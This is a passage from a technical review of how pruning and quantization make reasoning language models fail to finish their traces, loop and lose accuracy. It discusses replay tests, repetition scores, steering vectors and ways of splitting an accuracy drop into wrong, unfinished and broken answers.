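When sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share of correct answers on MATH-500 fell by 13.9 points. Unfinished attempts rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, which accounts for 13.0 of those points, while wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The programming results look similar, but on AIME, wrong and unfinished attempts rose by the same amount.

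Some of the wrong answers on AIME have little to do with pruning. Even at 10% sparsity, 21% of attempts were wrong, probably because the model solves hard problems only some of the time and often fails on a second attempt. From 10% to 60% sparsity, wrong answers rose by 7 percentage points and unfinished attempts by 19.

At 60% sparsity, 93.5% of the finished attempts on these MATH-500 problems were correct. Nguyen and colleagues infer that much of the model's reasoning ability survives pruning. But the problems the model finished may have been the easier ones, so this figure does not show how well it would have done on the rest.

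Their test of a larger token budget supports this doubt. They let the unfinished AIME traces continue to 65,536 tokens, four times the original limit.

| Sparsity | Unfinished at 16,384 tokens | Finished by 65,536 tokens | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 51 | 36 | 2 |
| 60% | 68 | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 97 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% sparsity, about half of the answers the model gave within the original token limit were correct, compared with 2 of the 36 it gave later. The unpruned model's late answers were all wrong. Long traces are evidently a sign that a problem is too hard for the model, whether or not it has been pruned. The token limit did not cause the failures at high sparsity, because most of those traces never ended.

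### Right answers in unfinished traces

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the model had reached the answer before it ran out of tokens by searching for the correct value after phrases such as "thus the answer". A check by a separate language model gave the same result on 96% of 250 traces. At 60% sparsity, the correct answer appeared in 41.4% of the 7-billion-weight student's unfinished MATH-500 traces and in 39.2% of the 14-billion-weight student's. It typically first appeared after about 2,000 tokens, less than a seventh of the way through the trace.

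These traces explain only part of the lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that counting them as correct would raise the smaller student's score from 70.2% to 75.2%, compared with 85.1% before pruning. This estimate looks low, since counting 41.4% of the student's 57 unfinished traces as correct would add about 9 points. Nguyen and colleagues may have used a stricter rule for what counts as stating an answer. Stated answers therefore account for between a third and three fifths of the loss. In the other unfinished traces, the model may never have solved the problem.

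A further experiment separates stopping from solving more cleanly and provides the study's best evidence for a failure to stop. The researchers cut the unpruned model's traces shortly after the right answer appeared, then had pruned versions continue each trace 32 times. On 80 MATH-500 problems, the 7-billion-weight student failed to finish 2% of these continuations at 50% sparsity, 15% at 60% and 65% at 70%. At 60% sparsity, it failed to finish almost as often as when it worked from the beginning, even though it no longer had to find the answer.

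### The replay test

A model ends its reasoning by producing a special marker. To test whether pruning had damaged the ability to predict that marker, Nguyen and colleagues replayed the unpruned model's correct traces through the pruned models and measured the probability each gave the marker at the point where the original trace ended. The table compares this probability with how often each pruned model left its own traces unfinished on MATH-500 problems that the unpruned model had solved.

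| Model | Sparsity | Probability of the marker in the replay | Own traces unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 0.996 | 4% |
| | 60% | 0.924 | 17% |
| | 70% | 0.040 | 67% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 0.992 | 13% |
| | 60% | 0.983 | 30% |
| | 70% | 0.578 | 99% |

The Qwen student's results on AIME were much the same, at 0.998, 0.957 and 0.036. Up to 60% sparsity, the marker was usually its top prediction in the right place. At 70% the signal was weak, but the marker was still far more likely there than earlier in the trace. The contrast is clearest in OpenThinker3, which at 70% sparsity gave the marker a probability of more than one half in the replay but almost never ended a trace of its own.

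The test shows that a moderately pruned model can recognise the end of a good solution, but not that it can write a good solution itself. The replay supplies thousands of correct tokens, including the closing sentences that make the marker easy to predict. Perplexity can hide damage for the same reason, since it is also measured on supplied text.

### A growing preference for repetition

Nguyen and colleagues then examined what the pruned models do instead of stopping. They found paragraphs in the unpruned model's traces that begin with words such as "wait" or "hmm", and compared two ways of continuing. One repeats the preceding paragraph, and the other is the paragraph that actually came next, which adds something new. Over the first 32 tokens, the score is

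Δ = log P(repeat) − log P(continue)

For the 7-billion-weight Qwen student on AIME, Δ averaged −15.3 before pruning, −11.9 at 50% sparsity, −9.6 at 60% and −5.0 at 70%. At −15.3, the repetition is about four million times less likely than the new paragraph, and at −5.0 it is about 150 times less likely. The shift was similar at randomly chosen paragraphs, so it is not specific to moments of doubt.

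Δ may have risen because pruning made the model worse at predicting new mathematics but left it able to copy, not because repetition became more attractive in itself. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the student's uncertainty about the next token hardly changed, but a model can be wrong more often without becoming less confident. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would help to settle this.

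When they wrote freely, the pruned models did repeat themselves more. The researchers measured repetition in the continuations that began after a stated answer, counting a paragraph as repetitive if its eight-word sequences overlapped heavily with those of an earlier one. On AIME, the chance that the Qwen student followed a non-repetitive paragraph with a repetitive one rose from 3.1% at 40% sparsity to 8.5% at 70%. Over the same range, the chance that it followed one repetitive paragraph with another rose from 23% to 31%.

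### Steering the model towards an answer

If some pruned models fail only because they don't stop, an intervention that makes them stop should restore accuracy without changing any weights. Nguyen and colleagues built a steering vector from the continuations described above. At each layer, they computed

r = average over starting points of [ mean activation (finished) − mean activation (unfinished) ]

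The two groups share the same problem and the same opening text, so most of what is specific to the problem cancels out. The vector v is r rescaled to the typical length of the residual stream at one layer. While the model generated text, αv was added at every token, where α sets the strength. The vectors were built from problems that were not in any of the tests.

The Llama student was steered at layer 9, close to layers 10 and 12, where other researchers had found effective backtracking vectors. But the new vector's average cosine similarity to a vector designed to suppress reflection was only 0.16, so it does more than suppress reflection.

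The table shows accuracy at 60% sparsity, including results for a simpler remedy that cuts off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and prompts the model for an answer.

| Student | Test | Unpruned | Pruned | Steered | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 59.2 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
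| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 82.4 | 30.0 | 36.6 | 35.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 58.7 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 88.4 | 67.6 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| | AIME 2025 | 54.2 | 26.7 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 73.2 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 38.9 |

Steering clearly helps the models stop. Across all six models at this sparsity, it raised the share of finished attempts by 11.2 points but accuracy by only 3.7 points. It also improved the unpruned models by 1.6 points, so not all of the gain comes from repairing the damage done by pruning.

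The gain from steering comes from attempts that had not finished. On MATH-500 at 60% sparsity, steering turned between 26% and 44% of the three Qwen students' unfinished attempts into correct ones, compared with 17% for a rerun without steering. Among attempts that had finished with a wrong answer, about 31% became correct with steering and 32% with a rerun.

Retraining the remaining weights on traces the same model generated before pruning recovered more of the programming ability, raising the 14-billion-weight student's LiveCodeBench score from 37.6 to 51.8. This suggests that at this sparsity, some of the damage probably does affect the ability to solve problems.

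### Looping in other compressed models

Uncompressed reasoning models also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping is more common at low temperature and in the smaller models of a family, and far more common in distilled students than in their teachers. All six models in the pruning study learned from written traces, so they may be unusually prone to looping. The study included no models trained with reinforcement learning.

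Other pruning studies describe similar failures. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that removing most of the experts from a mixture-of-experts model caused loops, while 2-bit quantization alone caused none. It also cites Song and Zheng, who found more truncated answers after expert pruning, and more repetition when the pruning was severe. Very small models may break down sooner and in a different way. In *When Pruning Breaks Reasoning*, Sharma and Shinde report that the reasoning of a Qwen model with half a billion weights lost logical coherence beyond 30% sparsity.

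Quantized models can loop too, depending on the model and the method. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, quantized two Qwen3 models to 2 bits with GPTQ and let them generate up to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 2-bit | 2-bit traces that ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | WinoGrande (common sense) | 88.5 | 77.5 | 98.0% |
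| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 23.6% |

Only the smaller model mostly failed to finish its traces. The larger model lost 11 points on the common-sense test while finishing nearly all its traces, so most of that loss came from wrong answers. On MATH-500 it lost 28 points but left only 15.8% of its traces unfinished, so at least 12 points of the loss came from finished traces.

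Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish loops that begin after the model has stated an answer from loops that begin before. When their system detects the first kind, it returns the stated answer. When it detects the second kind, it reruns the problem with the 16-bit model. This raised the smaller model's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2%, but an unknown part of the gain came from the reruns, so the new score doesn't measure how many problems the 2-bit model had solved.

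*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* uses GPT-5 to sort errors on MATH-500 by cause. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student, 3-bit AWQ raised the number of errors from 72 to 265. Errors in which the model found the right answer and then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139, which is 62% of the increase. 3-bit GPTQ damaged the same model in a different way. Errors of this kind rose only to 39, which is less than a third of the total increase in errors under GPTQ.

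The study also found that quantization changed the model's predictions most at words such as "wait" and "but", and least at mathematical symbols. Making 50 words like "wait" and "but" less likely shortened the traces and reduced the number of abandoned answers. This complicates using backtracking as a reasoning behaviour in importance scores, because a module that makes "wait" more likely may score highly for backtracking and still contribute to failures in a quantized model.

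### Splitting an accuracy drop

An importance test should therefore report how the model failed as well as how often. If every attempt is correct, wrong, unfinished or broken text, the shares add up to one, and

drop in accuracy = rise in wrong answers + rise in unfinished traces + rise in broken text

Gibberish that runs to the token limit fits both the broken and unfinished categories, so the categories need a fixed order. Researchers could first set aside unreadable text, then separate finished traces from unfinished ones, and finally check whether the unfinished ones contain the right answer.

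Suppose that damaging either of two modules lowers accuracy by 20 points. Damaging the first raises wrong answers by 18 points and unfinished traces by 2. Damaging the second raises wrong answers by 2 points and unfinished traces by 18, and most of those unfinished traces contain the right answer. The modules are equally important if measured by accuracy alone, but only the first result suggests that the model has become worse at solving problems.

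The single-module rounding tests on the Llama student also need to separate broken text from wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues saw much more gibberish after rounding the final layer's up projection than after rounding the first layer's, although the model with the rounded first-layer projection scored lower on AIME. Broken text may account for much of the loss from rounding the final-layer projection, while wrong answers may account for more of the loss from rounding the first-layer one.

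### Weights that matter at the moment of stopping

A score can also miss parts that a model needs to stop. In *RTAQ*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models quantized to about 2 bits. They found that about 2% of the experts were active at least 80% of the time just before a model ended its reasoning. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, about 83% of these experts were active at that point, compared with 5 to 7% during the rest of the reasoning.

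Standard sensitivity scores did not reliably identify these experts. On a scale where 100 is the most important, their median ranks under three such scores were between 62 and 75. Their median rank under a fourth score was 94, but 39% of them were still outside the top tenth.

This happens because these scores average over all tokens. If damaging one expert raises the loss by 2 at the end marker of a 10,000-token trace and nowhere else, the average loss rises by 0.0002. A second expert whose damage raises the loss by 0.01 at every token looks 50 times as important, although only the first expert may be needed to stop. Zhang and colleagues' module scores could have a similar gap, because ending the trace is not one of their four reasoning behaviours.

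Choi and colleagues kept these experts at 3 bits and gave the others fewer bits to compensate. On LiveCodeBench, where unfinished traces were most common, this protection shortened the average response from 43,100 to 37,500 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, where about 95% of responses already ended, it made responses slightly longer but raised the accuracy of finished answers from 78.9% to 81.9%. The protected experts therefore seem to affect answer quality as well as the decision to stop.
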